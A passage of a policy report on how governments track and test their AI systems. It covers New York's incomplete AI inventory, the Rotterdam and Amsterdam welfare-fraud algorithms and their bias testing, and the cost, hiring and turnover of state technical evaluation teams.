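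New York's technology office published the state's first inventory of its AI systems on December 30, 2025. In *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, Zou (2026) counted 19 programs from 13 of roughly 100 agencies, ranging from Google Translate to companion robots for lonely older people. The motor vehicle department listed two tools but omitted the facial recognition system it has used since 2010, which the Comptroller had singled out eight months earlier.

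Zou found other gaps by comparing the inventory with public information. State contract records showed that the State Police used Dataminr, a service that scans for threats, but the inventory had no entries for the police. It also omitted chatbots used by seven county social services departments. Some systems may be absent for legitimate reasons, since agencies can ask to withhold tools for privacy or safety. But the technology office has not disclosed how many it withheld, so outsiders cannot tell whether a missing system was withheld or overlooked.

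The office warned readers that it had not independently validated the entries. Its director, Dru Rai, told a budget hearing that the list was probably "smaller than it should be". The office has since provided more training and documentation, but in June 2026 it dropped a rule requiring some agencies to assess the risks of their AI tools jointly with the office. The next inventory is due on December 30, 2026.

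New York's own use of AI is growing quickly. In April, Governor Kathy Hochul announced that an AI assistant would expand from a pilot with 1,200 people to the full workforce of more than 100,000 (Sofi 2026, *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance*). Readers will learn little about how those people use a general-purpose assistant from an inventory that lists programs by name.

### New York City three years after its audit

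The Comptroller published an earlier audit of the city's AI governance in 2023. It covered January 2019 to November 2022 and looked at a sample of agencies, including the police, schools, buildings and children's services. The auditors found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches".

Their 2026 follow-up found that the city had only partly carried out the recommendations by April. City & State reports that the city had defined AI, set up a steering committee and begun assessing the risks of tools. It still had no complete inventory, no consistent citywide standards and no formal way for the public to raise concerns, and some of the risk assessments were voluntary.

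The city replied that its annual list of algorithmic tools, published in March, was the longest yet. That is some progress, but a longer list can also mean that agencies are using more tools, and it does not show how many tools are missing from it. New laws require the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and handle complaints. By late summer the city had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

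### Must laws like this fail?

Copeland and Glaberson think California's law was bound to fail, and that similar laws elsewhere have failed for the same reasons. Agencies decide what to disclose and face no consequences for omissions. They can also describe their technology in flattering or vague terms, as New York's police have done under a city law on surveillance tools. The researchers' deeper objection is that legislators who pass a transparency law accept the use of these systems from the start. The state then builds an expensive bureaucracy around the systems, which makes them harder to remove and makes them seem normal.

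The natural reply is that nobody has tried an inventory in which someone checks the answers. AB 302 did not require the department to check them, and the governor's first budget proposal after it passed left out the staff the department had asked for. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists told Zou that the federal government's inventory works better because agencies must apply clearer criteria and put their systems through several stages of review. The New York audits show that outsiders with access can find systems that agencies overlook or exempt.

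The reply is convincing about the missing systems. California barely checked, so its experience does not prove that checking fails, and there is little sign so far of the expensive bureaucracy. But verification would not answer the deeper objection. Even with a complete and accurate inventory, California's prisons could still use COMPAS, however badly it performed, unless someone had the power to restrict it. New York City's slow progress also suggests that good audits do not produce quick changes when agencies can treat the recommendations as optional.

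### What two or three technical staff could have found

Three people would have cost about $820,000 a year, based on the department's estimate of $1.37 million for five. Starting with documents the state already had, they would have found the three corrections systems through the prison regulations and the analyses of AB 302, and probably the other three by searching contracts. Staff in New York could have found the facial recognition software in the Comptroller's audit and the police's use of Dataminr in contract records, where a journalist found it.

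They would then have had to ask more specific questions. A busy official who has never heard the term "ADS" may answer "no" to "Is ADS used?" The same official is much less likely to answer wrongly if asked "Do your counsellors see a COMPAS score before they choose a programme?" For each known system that an agency left out, the team could have asked for a written reason and a demonstration. They could also have picked 20 of the agencies that answered "no" and interviewed the staff who make decisions about people.

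Little of this requires advanced engineering. Technical knowledge would help most with borderline cases, such as deciding whether the Department of Rehabilitation's system only compiles data, or confirming that a camera's automated features are off. The team would also need some authority, because under the current arrangement it could tell an agency that its answer was wrong, but the agency would still decide what to include in the inventory.

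Even a good team would miss some systems. A vendor can add an AI feature to software that an agency bought years ago, and a subcontractor may use a tool that appears in no state contract. Caseworkers can also paste a file into a chatbot without telling anyone. To find these uses, the team would have to visit offices regularly and watch how staff make decisions.

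## Two Dutch cities testing their welfare algorithms

Rotterdam and Amsterdam had each examined one AI system in detail before California or New York had published a list of its systems. Both cities had built models to choose which welfare cases to investigate. Dutch cities run the national welfare scheme. Their investigators can demand bank statements, summon people to interviews and visit their homes, which can frighten even people who have done nothing wrong.

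The Dutch national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to build risk profiles, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The article is part of a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom.

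### Rotterdam's audit office reads the model's inputs

From 2017, Rotterdam used a model that the consulting firm Accenture helped build to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by the risk that they were breaking the rules. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model used 315 variables for each person, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. It ran them through 500 decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it, and produced a score between 0 and 1. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. Accenture promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", and a Rotterdam alderman told a broadcaster that neither the model's input nor its output was biased, as the Pulitzer Center recounts.

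Rotterdam's audit office, the Rekenkamer, is independent of the mayor and aldermen who run the city. The Dutch Municipalities Act lets the office examine any document held by the administration that the office needs for its work, and requires officials to answer its questions. The office could therefore investigate the model without a complaint or the consent of the department that used it.

Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), published in April 2021, found that the city had no complete list of its algorithms, nobody with final responsibility for them, and no guidelines for evaluating them. The city did not check whether they worked better than older methods. The auditors could not trace how officials had settled ethical questions about the welfare model, and people the city called in could not find out what part the model had played. The auditors also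 objected to one variable, low literacy, because it could act as a proxy, or stand-in, for a characteristic such as ethnic origin.

This was good document review. Someone who knows discrimination law can spot a suspect variable in a list without running any code, and the one found here contradicted the alderman's assurance. But the office warned only that the results might be biased. Its summary gives no rates for any group and does not mention running the model.

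The city accepted all six recommendations. It hired the consultancy Berenschot to design a system of controls. Wierenga, Verbeek and Al-Saqaff (2021) set out the system that July in *Governance voor de verantwoorde toepassing van hoog-risico-algoritmen in de gemeente Rotterdam*. The plan included a new post for an algorithm expert, an outside advisory board and a three-question test for spotting risky systems. One question was whether staff could explain the algorithm fully and briefly to an average resident.

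Rotterdam also stopped using the model, although accounts differ on when and why. Lighthouse Reports says the city put it on hold in mid-2021, while the national Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients* gives an end date of February 2022. The Pulitzer Center article credits the journalists' investigation with forcing the suspension, but they did not publish the investigation until 2023. The audit and the city's internal tests probably had more influence. The internal tests had found bias that staff could not remove.

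Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage Ontwikkeling algoritme heronderzoeken (Pilotfase)* (2023) describes a replacement that the city's own data scientists were building with more explainable methods. They planned to train it only on data about people the city had picked at random, so that it would not learn the habits of earlier investigators. The city's answers to council questions indicate that it abandoned this model too in 2023.

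### What the journalists found by running it

Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the Rotterdam model. The city handed over the source code and the model file but refused to release the training data. It then disclosed much of that data by accident, in the code behind some charts.

Because the journalists had the data and the model, they could change only one fact about each person. To test the effect of gender, they scored two copies of the records, one with everyone set to male and the other with everyone set to female. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be placed in the high-risk group. The auditors had worried about language, and the journalists found that people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch to be placed in that group. When the journalists combined several traits, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as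 a single Dutch man to be flagged.

They also found faults that the audit office's summary does not mention. Age was the model's most important variable, yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880. The city had written a script to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but confirmed that it had not used the script. An auditor might have found that by asking for the script's results.

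The model was also not very accurate. The city's own evaluation found it 50% more accurate than picking people at random. Random checks found some breach of the rules, deliberate or not, in about 21% of recipients. If the two figures are comparable, about 32% of the people the model selected had broken a rule.

The journalists could show how the model used each trait, but not how often it was wrong about each group, because they did not know which people in the data had actually broken the rules. A higher score for young people might partly reflect more mistakes by young people. Amsterdam had the records to compare error rates between groups.

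### Amsterdam builds Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers were screening new welfare applications and sending suspicious ones to investigators, who found nothing wrong in more than half of those cases. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the screening, flag fewer people and be right more often. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

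The designers chose a type of model that let staff inspect how it reached its scores, and gave it 15 variables, such as a person's assets and past benefits. They left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

In Lighthouse Reports' analysis of Smart Check, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The labels also depended on caseworkers' judgement, so the model could learn their prejudices.

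The city sought advice from its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. Comments from the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients, led the city to drop some variables, including age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also objected, but neither he nor the council had the power to stop the project.

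### Four ways to count a wrong flag

The city had to decide what counted as unfair before it could test for bias. The figures below, from Lighthouse Reports' analysis, describe the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
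| Share flagged among applicants with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures and against Dutch applicants on the other. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

No adjustment could have equalised all four measures across the two groups. The second measure is the first multiplied by the third, and the fourth is the second divided by the share of the group with nothing wrong. The table implies that this share was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. If the first three measures were equal, the fourth would have to differ unless the model never flagged anyone wrongly. The shares are based on human judgements, so some of the difference between them may also reflect bias.

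### The correction and the live pilot

The city's analysts tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The analysts also measured the caseworkers' errors, which governments rarely do before replacing people with software.

The model wrongly flagged non-Western nationals almost twice as often as Western ones. To correct this, the analysts changed how much each training case counted. They gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less among cases worth investigating, and did the reverse among cases with nothing wrong. The gap almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

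During the pilot, from June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model was again biased, but in the opposite direction.

| Screening method | Wrong flags by nationality | Wrong flags by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More often Dutch | More often women |
| First model | Non-Dutch 30% more often | Men 14% more often |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | About equal | Still more often men |
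| Corrected model, live pilot | More often Dutch | Women 22% more often |

Because the pilot was small, chance may explain part of this. If half of the 1,600 applications came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the women and 12.3% of the men, it would have wrongly flagged women 22% more often. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, which would have helped settle the question.

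The model also failed at its main task. It sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at picking the right ones. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed the first problem by raising the 0.56 threshold, but found the reversed bias harder to explain. The comparison with caseworkers is a little uncertain because the Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the human screening.

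An auditor who checked the corrected model in early 2023 using only past applications would probably have approved it. Deloitte and the official advisers had approved the project, and the model scored well on the city's preferred measure. The fault appeared only when staff ran the model on new applicants and investigated the results.

In November 2023 the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot. He later said that such a biased algorithm would have been very difficult to justify. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, though the first figure is rough because existing staff did most of the work. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased.

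### How independent was the testing?

Amsterdam tested its own model directly, but the analysts who looked for faults worked for the city, which wanted the model to succeed. They were honest about what they found, perhaps because they expected the city to cancel the project if the bias remained. However, they had not checked whether the model treated parents differently. Lighthouse Reports did, and found that parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged and that the bias correction had made this worse.

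Data protection law prevented the city from giving the journalists individual records. The journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them and sent back totals for eight demographic splits. The journalists had to trust those totals. They saw no sign of tampering, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

In Rotterdam, the independent audit office reviewed documents and journalists tested the model directly. No independent public office ran the model in either city. The Rotterdam audit office had the legal access to try, and would mainly have needed one or two data scientists. The work doesn't require rare expertise, as Berkers was only in his second job after university when he worked on Smart Check.

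### What the cities do now

Rotterdam now picks welfare recipients for review at random or by theme, according to a city leaflet. Since September 2025, however, it has used an algorithm that helps to deduct other income from people's benefits, as the Algorithm Register's *Support and Automatic Income Settlement Assistance (OIB-AIV)* records.

In a second investigation, in 2024, the audit office found more than 60 algorithms that might be risky, while the city's register listed only 20 that September, eight of them high-risk. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2* reports that the office's director called internal oversight "weak" and wanted politicians, not officials, to make the ethical choices. The city's response includes the rules set out in Versteeg's *Rotterdams Algoritmekader 2025-2028* (2025). Algorithm experts now guide departments through a risk assessment,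 and departments must say in advance how well a system has to perform and by when.

Amsterdam still relies on caseworkers to screen applications. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser there, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate applicants again. The city had promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but postponed it several times.

Other Dutch cities have a mixed record. Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'* (December 2025) concluded that Utrecht's staff did not always follow the city's rules on algorithms. When Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights group, asked the ten largest cities for their impact assessments, eight missed the legal deadline for deciding on the request.

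### Systems that a government does not own

Rotterdam and Amsterdam each had a model file they could hand over. A government that buys software often gets only the scores, and the vendor may treat the rest as a trade secret. The Dutch national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, tested nine government algorithms for *Algoritmes getoetst*, and only three passed. The report's conclusions separately address the agreements and monitoring that agencies need when they outsource an algorithm.

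Even so, a government could repeat much of Amsterdam's testing on a system it merely uses. To fill in the table of wrong flags, analysts need to know whom the software flagged, what investigators found and which group each person belongs to. An agency that keeps good records would have all of this without the vendor's help. California's unemployment agency, for example, could work out how often its Thomson Reuters software flags honest claims and, where it records which groups claimants belong to, test for differences between them. To learn what the software missed, it would also have to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims.

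The agency would have more trouble finding the cause. It could not spot a proxy, as Rotterdam's auditors did, without the list of variables, or try Amsterdam's correction without the training data. It could still run paired tests with invented cases if the contract allowed it. The agency should demand such access before signing, and Rotterdam plans to issue guidance on what to require from suppliers.

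Private systems are harder to test. To test a hiring tool this way, a city would need legal power over both the employer and the vendor. Amsterdam ran the journalists' tests itself and returned the totals, and a city could ask the employer and vendor to do the same. But a company facing a fine has more reason to alter the numbers, so an inspector would need to watch the run or check a sample of the raw records. Frontier models do so many different jobs that no agency could use its case files to measure how often they go wrong.

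## Hiring and keeping technical staff in state governments

Amsterdam could test its welfare model because it already employed data scientists. Nearly every American state now has an official in charge of AI, but many of those officials have few technical staff and no budget of their own.

In November 2026 the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO), which represents the heads of states' central technology agencies, published a survey of AI officers in 33 states and territories. According to StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026), 75% named staff shortages among their biggest challenges, and 56% said their state had no dedicated AI budget. Only 44% could set statewide AI policies and standards alone, another 16% shared that power, and just over half could enforce the policies.

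AI officers have an interest in saying they need more people, and NASCIO argues in the same report that these officers should have full authority over standards. The budget figure is harder to dismiss because whether an office has its own budget is a matter of fact.

### How little a job title proves

In 2023, fewer than 20% of states had a chief AI officer or someone with a similar title. By NASCIO's latest count, at least 46 states have a person directing AI, and 25 have someone with AI in their title.

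At least part of this growth came from retitling existing jobs. Govern For America's *AI x Talent* (2025), based on interviews with the officials who lead AI work in 13 states, found that states had generally given the work to people they already employed and added "AI" to their titles, because they had no money for new posts.

The roles could also disappear easily. In most cases, a state chief information officer (CIO) created the role by directive, and no statute or executive order requires it. The median CIO has held the job for just over two years, according to NASCIO's *State CIOs Navigate Through Uncertainty* (2025), and the next one may have other priorities.

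Some states have recruited from outside government. GovTech's *Illinois’ First Chief AI Officer Is From the Private Sector* (2026) reports that Illinois hired Kader Sakkaria for the job in 2026, a year after creating the post. The hire suggests that a state can attract a senior outsider, but we can't tell from it whether Sakkaria will have staff to examine AI systems.

The teams that AI officers want might not do much evaluation either. Most of the officers Govern For America interviewed described a core of three people, none of whom would test systems: a director, a policy manager who reviews proposed uses of AI, and a product manager who works out which uses are worth paying for. The officers had generally asked for teams of three to five, and many expected to wait through several annual or two-year budgets before getting them. The CIO who made the request may have left by then.

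The non-profit Code for America found a similar imbalance when it graded the 50 states and Washington, D.C., on a four-step scale for its *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026). Twenty-six of the 51 received one of the top two grades for readiness, which covers leadership, training and infrastructure. For measuring what their AI achieves, 29 received the lowest grade and none the highest. Illinois scored well on readiness but received the lowest grade for measurement. The grades are based mainly on public documents, so a state that measures its systems without publishing the results would score too low.

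### How a state fills a technical post

A state manager who wants to hire an engineer to check audits of hiring software usually has to fit the job into an existing classification, a standard description that covers similar work across many agencies. Texas has 20 series of information technology jobs, from programmer to telecommunications specialist, and none has AI or machine learning in its name. The state would probably classify the engineer as a "systems analyst" or an "information technology auditor", and people searching for AI jobs might never see the advertisement.

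A job's classification sets its pay band. A manager can usually choose a salary within the band but cannot go above it, even for an unusually good candidate. Moving a whole class of jobs to a higher band may require a decision by the state's personnel agency or, as in Texas, by the legislature.

Many states then require an examination, or a scored review of each applicant's education and experience. They rank applicants by score, and the manager may have to choose from the people near the top. An engineer who missed the examination is not on the list, however good they are. The examination may also test general computing knowledge that has little to do with evaluating a model.

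Before making an offer, a manager may need approval from the budget office or the governor's staff to fill the post. A hiring freeze can stop the process even when the legislature has funded the salary. Freezes have become more common. In *State and Local Government Workforce Survey Report 2026* (Young, 2026), a survey of 606 public human resources managers, 18% of governments reported a freeze in the past year, up from 2% in 2023.

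States lose many younger candidates before they start recruiting. University careers advisers told Govern For America that companies recruit early in the academic year, while governments wait until many students have accepted other offers. States often advertise only on their own websites, in language that students do not recognise from private job postings. One adviser said, "The process is opaque; the websites are outdated, the timelines are long."

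Govern For America argues that more young technical people want government jobs than governments have places for. Its main evidence is that government jobs attracted 7.4% of graduates' applications in 2024, up from 5.5% in 2023. But that figure comes from a survey of about 2,700 students and covers government jobs of every kind, so it does not show that many people able to evaluate AI systems want to work for a state. The organisation also has an interest in the argument, because it runs a fellowship that places graduates in state agencies.

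### Vacancies, turnover and retirements

State technology jobs are easier to fill than the hiring process might suggest. In Young's survey, 35% of managers had trouble filling information technology posts, compared with 66% for engineers and 58% for police officers. The share of managers who had to readvertise jobs very or somewhat frequently fell from 52% in 2023 to 31%. Most respondents work for local governments, and the technology category includes help-desk staff as well as data scientists, so the results are only a rough guide to the market for AI evaluators.

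But time to hire rose for 30% of the managers and fell for 23%. Minnesota Management and Budget, the state's finance and personnel agency, publishes lists of jobs that have been open for a long time. One information technology specialist job from January 2025 was still open a year later, and another from December 2025 appeared on a later list.

Texas publishes unusually detailed figures on which state employees leave their jobs. The figures in the table come from *An Annual Report on Classified Employee Turnover for Fiscal Year 2025* (Texas State Auditor's Office, 2026).

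| Texas state employees | Turnover, fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|
| All staff | 15.4% |
| All information technology staff | 8.9% |
| Programmers | 8.5% |
| Cybersecurity analysts | 9.1% |
| Information technology auditors | 6.3% |
| Staff of the state technology agency, including moves to other agencies | 10.4% |

These figures do not fit the common belief that technical staff quickly leave government for better pay. But they describe people who had already accepted a state salary, and most were not doing work that AI companies compete for. Some of the groups are also very small. The 28.6% departure rate for cybersecurity officers, for example, represents two people out of about seven.

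Retirements from Texas state government rose by a fifth in a year, to 3,383 across all jobs. The auditors think some employees delayed retiring so that recent pay rises would increase their pensions, which for many depend on their 36 highest-paid months. Across the country, 30% of Young's respondents saw more retirements in 2025 than in 2024, and 15% saw fewer. More than half had no formal plan for replacing key staff, which matters a good deal when only one person on a team understands a test.

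### What a ten-person evaluation team would cost

State pay looks reasonable for ordinary technical work. In Young's survey, 64% of managers thought their wages were competitive and 92% thought their benefits were. The gap between state pay and what other employers offer is much wider for people who evaluate AI systems.

Colorado's legislative analysts recently budgeted $46,190 for 0.4 of an assistant attorney general position to work on AI regulation. That comes to about $115,000 for a full year, or $141,000 with insurance and other central costs. The Institute for Progress's figure for the national testing center is $195,200, about 69% more than the $115,000. AI companies often pay even more and also give employees shares.

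The table shows the cost of a team of ten at both rates. It uses the lawyer's cost to approximate that of an experienced state engineer, and includes $5,000 per person for training.

| Yearly cost | At Colorado's rate for an assistant attorney general | At the rate assumed for the national center |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1.15 million | $1.95 million |
| Benefits and overhead | $0.25 million | $1.55 million |
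| Computing | $0.28 million | $0.28 million |
| Training | $0.05 million | $0.05 million |
| Total | $1.74 million | $3.83 million |

The computing figure is 8% of staff and overhead costs at the national center's rate, following the institute's allowance. It is the same in both columns because the cost of running a model doesn't depend on the tester's pay.

The lower total is probably an underestimate because Colorado's figure may omit some of the overhead that the institute counted. Ten people, plus the same computing and training, would cost about $3.1 million at the rate California's technology department expected to pay its inventory staff.

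A team on ordinary state pay could plausibly check hiring tools and test the systems that agencies use for benefits or parole. It would struggle to recruit specialists in frontier models, and the table includes no money for the biologists and chemists who help test those models.

### What happens when people leave

If 20% of the team leaves each year, each person stays for five years on average. If the state then takes six months to refill a post, the post is empty for 0.5 of every 5.5 years, or about 9% of the time. Of the first ten people, eight remain after one year and about 6.4 after two.

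The 20% rate is a stress test, more than double the rate for information technology staff in Texas. The table shows how much the results depend on this assumption.

| Yearly turnover | Basis | Share of posts empty | First ten people remaining after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.9% | Texas information technology staff | 4% | 8.3 |
| 15.4% | All Texas state staff | 7% | 7.2 |
| 20% | Stress test | 9% | 6.4 |

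A team with one post in ten empty also loses capacity while new staff learn the job. If that takes six months, then at 20% turnover nearly a fifth of the team's posts are either empty or held by someone still learning. One official told Govern For America that new technology staff can take up to five years to contribute fully. If that were true of evaluators, many would leave at about the time they became fully useful.

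Senior staff have to train new hires, and several states said theirs had little time for it. Departures also do more harm when nobody else on the team can do the job. A team that loses one of its four data analysts can carry on with fewer cases, but if its only machine-learning engineer leaves, it may have to stop testing until the state finds another.

### How many people Colorado expected to need

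Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, shows that legislators may expect enforcement to take few people. The law imposed a duty of care against algorithmic discrimination and required companies to assess the effects of their AI systems and review them every year. The attorney general would enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024), which estimates what the law would cost the state, included no new staff or money for the attorney general's department. Legislative analysts expected the department's workload to rise only slightly as complaints came in, and thought existing staff could also read the reports of discrimination that developers had to submit. When estimating the courts' workload, the analysts assumed that companies would obey the law.

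The Judicial Department disagreed with the estimate and asked for 7.6 full-time posts and $673,957 in the first year, mostly for probation services. These staff would have brought the department's own systems into compliance with the law rather than policing companies. The department thought the law covered any work a computer did without a human. The analysts read it more narrowly and turned down the request.

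Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) explains that in 2024 the staff assumed the law would not apply to any existing state computer system, because most of those systems followed rules that people had programmed. Software companies have since added generative AI to many ordinary products, and the state's technology office has had to catalogue those products and assess their risks.

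The 2024 law never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026. In April 2026, a federal court ordered the attorney general not to start enforcing it, or any law amending it, until the state had finished its rules and the court had ruled in a case brought by the AI company xAI. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement with fewer duties for companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

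The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027. It relies mainly on disclosure. Companies must tell people when automated technology materially influences an important decision about them, and explain decisions that go against them. They must also keep compliance records for three years, which an investigator could request.

But the state has planned for very little investigating. On May 4, the Colorado General Assembly (2026) published a preliminary estimate of 0.8 of a position and $120,596. Two days later, the analysts halved the staffing and cut the cost to $56,286. That money covers part of a lawyer's time to write the rules in the first year, and nothing after that. It is about 3% of the yearly cost of the cheaper ten-person team and doesn't fund an engineer or data analyst.

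The attorney general can move staff from other work, and the legislature can add money in a later budget. But for now, the department plans to review complaints and investigate them as its resources allow. New York City took much the same approach to software used in hiring and received almost no complaints.

### The remedies that states have tried

Texas gave eligible state staff 5% pay rises in July 2023 and again in fiscal year 2025, and moved more than 500 job classes to higher pay bands. Turnover fell from 22.7% in fiscal year 2022 to 15.4% in 2025, which the state's auditors attribute partly to the pay rises. But the largest fall, to 18.7%, came in the year to August 2023 (Texas State Auditor's Office, *An Annual Report on Classified Employee Turnover for Fiscal Year 2023*, 2024). The first rise took effect only in the last two months of that year, so a weaker job market may have contributed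 more than the rises did.

General rises would not close the gap for AI evaluators anyway, since two rises of 5% would take a $115,000 salary only to about $127,000. A special pay band could match the national center's assumed salary for roughly $80,000 more per person, or $800,000 for the team. But engineers doing other work for the same state might reasonably ask why they earn so much less. The share of governments giving targeted rises to particular jobs fell from 27% in 2023 to 19% in 2026.

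Hiring bonuses cost less because the state pays them once, but they do little to keep someone in their third year. Among managers who used them, 64% told Young that they helped recruitment, down from 78% the year before.

Skills-based hiring means judging candidates by what they can do instead of requiring a degree. Young reports that 72% of governments that dropped degree requirements received more applications. About as many managers said the quality of applicants had improved as said it had worsened. Only 3% of governments compare the job performance of employees with and without degrees, so few know whether the change works.

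For an evaluation team, dropping the degree requirement may matter less than the test that replaces it. A state could give candidates a flawed bias audit and ask them to find the errors. This would reveal more about their ability to do the work than a general computing exam. An experienced engineer could mark it, though a state without one would have to borrow one.

Siegel Singh cites the United States Digital Service and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as federal examples of this kind of hiring, and credits them with recruiting skilled staff at less than half the private sector's cost. Both recruited for national roles, and a low recruiting cost does not show that people stayed.

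Remote work has some of the best survey results, with 73% of managers saying flexible arrangements helped them recruit or keep staff. These are managers' opinions of their own policies, not a comparison with governments that don't offer such arrangements. Only 14% of governments offer regular full-time remote work, and 7% allow it from outside the metropolitan area or state. An evaluation team could gain a lot by hiring across state lines, since much of its work involves analysing data that can be sent over a secure connection. Staff handling a model with its safeguards removed might still have to work in a secure office.

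The federal layoffs that began in 2025 gave states an unusual chance to recruit people who already knew government. About 24% of the governments in Young's survey hired at least one former federal worker in the past year, but mostly in management, finance and public safety. Only 4% rated outreach to federal employees among their most successful recruiting methods. Some former federal workers are willing to move, though. Of those hired through Civic Match, a service that directs them to state and local jobs, 30% relocated at least 100 miles.

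Closer ties with universities have produced a few technical hires. In 2024, Massachusetts worked with Northeastern University to mentor 15 students, who built a chatbot to help call-centre staff find information. Several students came back as interns or employees, including three or four who joined the state's AI team. Three or four people would add a lot to a team of ten, but they would need experienced colleagues to teach them. Fixed-term fellows, another common source of young staff, need the same help.

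### Could AI tools do some of the work?

AI tools already do much of the work of document review well. In San José, city employees have built a system that checks contractors' submissions for missing information and drafts replies. The Aspen Policy Academy, which trains people to work on public policy, has proposed an AI-assisted tool for finding gaps in states' AI policies (StateScoop, *States could use AI to keep their own AI policies up to date*, 2026). A similar tool could compare a developer's safety report with the developer's earlier promises and flag any that are missing.

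AI agents can also help with audits and testing. Given an employer's applicant log, an agent could recalculate the impact ratios, try different ways of grouping the jobs and write hundreds of matched applications for a paired test. An analyst would then check the method and look into anything odd.

The published evidence from states is mostly old and covers other kinds of work. In a Pennsylvania pilot that began in January 2024, 175 employees estimated that ChatGPT saved them 95 minutes a day on administrative tasks. That is about a fifth of an eight-hour day, equivalent to adding two people to a team of ten. The employees' estimates may be inaccurate, but the models they used were far weaker than today's.

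Only 3% of Young's respondents said that AI had led their government to eliminate posts or leave them vacant. The tools may still save much time, which an understaffed office can use to clear a backlog.

The tools still depend on people who know what makes a good check. Before Vermont could automate its code reviews, staff had to carefully describe each rule and what would violate it. Someone also has to review the output. In a 2025 survey that Young cites, 28% of state and local employees said that people rarely or never reviewed AI-generated content. An evaluation team that rarely or never reviewed its tools' output could accuse an employer of discrimination because of a mistake in its own software.

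Frontier oversight raises another problem because a state might use a company's model to examine that company. The team could reduce the risk by repeating important checks with a rival's model or with an open one that it runs itself. The state would also still need people to settle disputes over access to an applicant log and to testify in court about how it ran a test. The companies have the same tools, so they can produce longer reports and release new versions more often.

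With good tools, four or five people could probably handle the document review and audit supervision that a state might otherwise hire ten people to do. But each departure would then take away more of the team's capacity. At 20% yearly turnover, a team of four has about a 59% chance of losing at least a quarter of its staff within a year.

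## Fellowships and government digital service teams

Some governments get around slow civil service hiring by recruiting technologists for fixed terms. A fellowship places someone in an agency for a year or two. A non-profit usually recruits and trains the fellows, and the agency or a foundation pays them. A digital service team is a small standing unit of engineers, designers and product managers (who decide what a piece of software should do), though its members may serve fixed terms. It often recruits its own staff and helps one agency after another.

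Fellowships and digital service teams have brought capable people into government. But nearly all of them came to build or improve public services, and very few have tested an AI system for faults.

### Govern For America's fellows

Govern For America, the non-profit that interviewed state AI officials for its 2025 study, places recent graduates in state and local agencies for two years. Its first cohort had 15 people, with backgrounds including public policy, computer science and public health, according to StateScoop's *Govern for America hopes first cohort spurs interest in government work*. Since that cohort began in 2019, the organisation has placed 93 fellows in 38 state agencies, according to Public Sector Network's *Govern For America*. Even if all of them could evaluate AI systems, there would be fewer than two evaluators per state on average.

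According to Govern For America's *Host a Fellow*, the agency pays the fellow's full salary and benefits, plus a programme fee, and provides a manager to mentor the fellow. The agency is therefore paying someone else to find and train a good candidate, but it still needs money for the post and an experienced colleague to supervise the work.

At least one former fellow now has a senior AI job. Harrison MacRae directs emerging technologies for Pennsylvania, where he oversees the state's generative AI strategy and led its year-long ChatGPT pilot.

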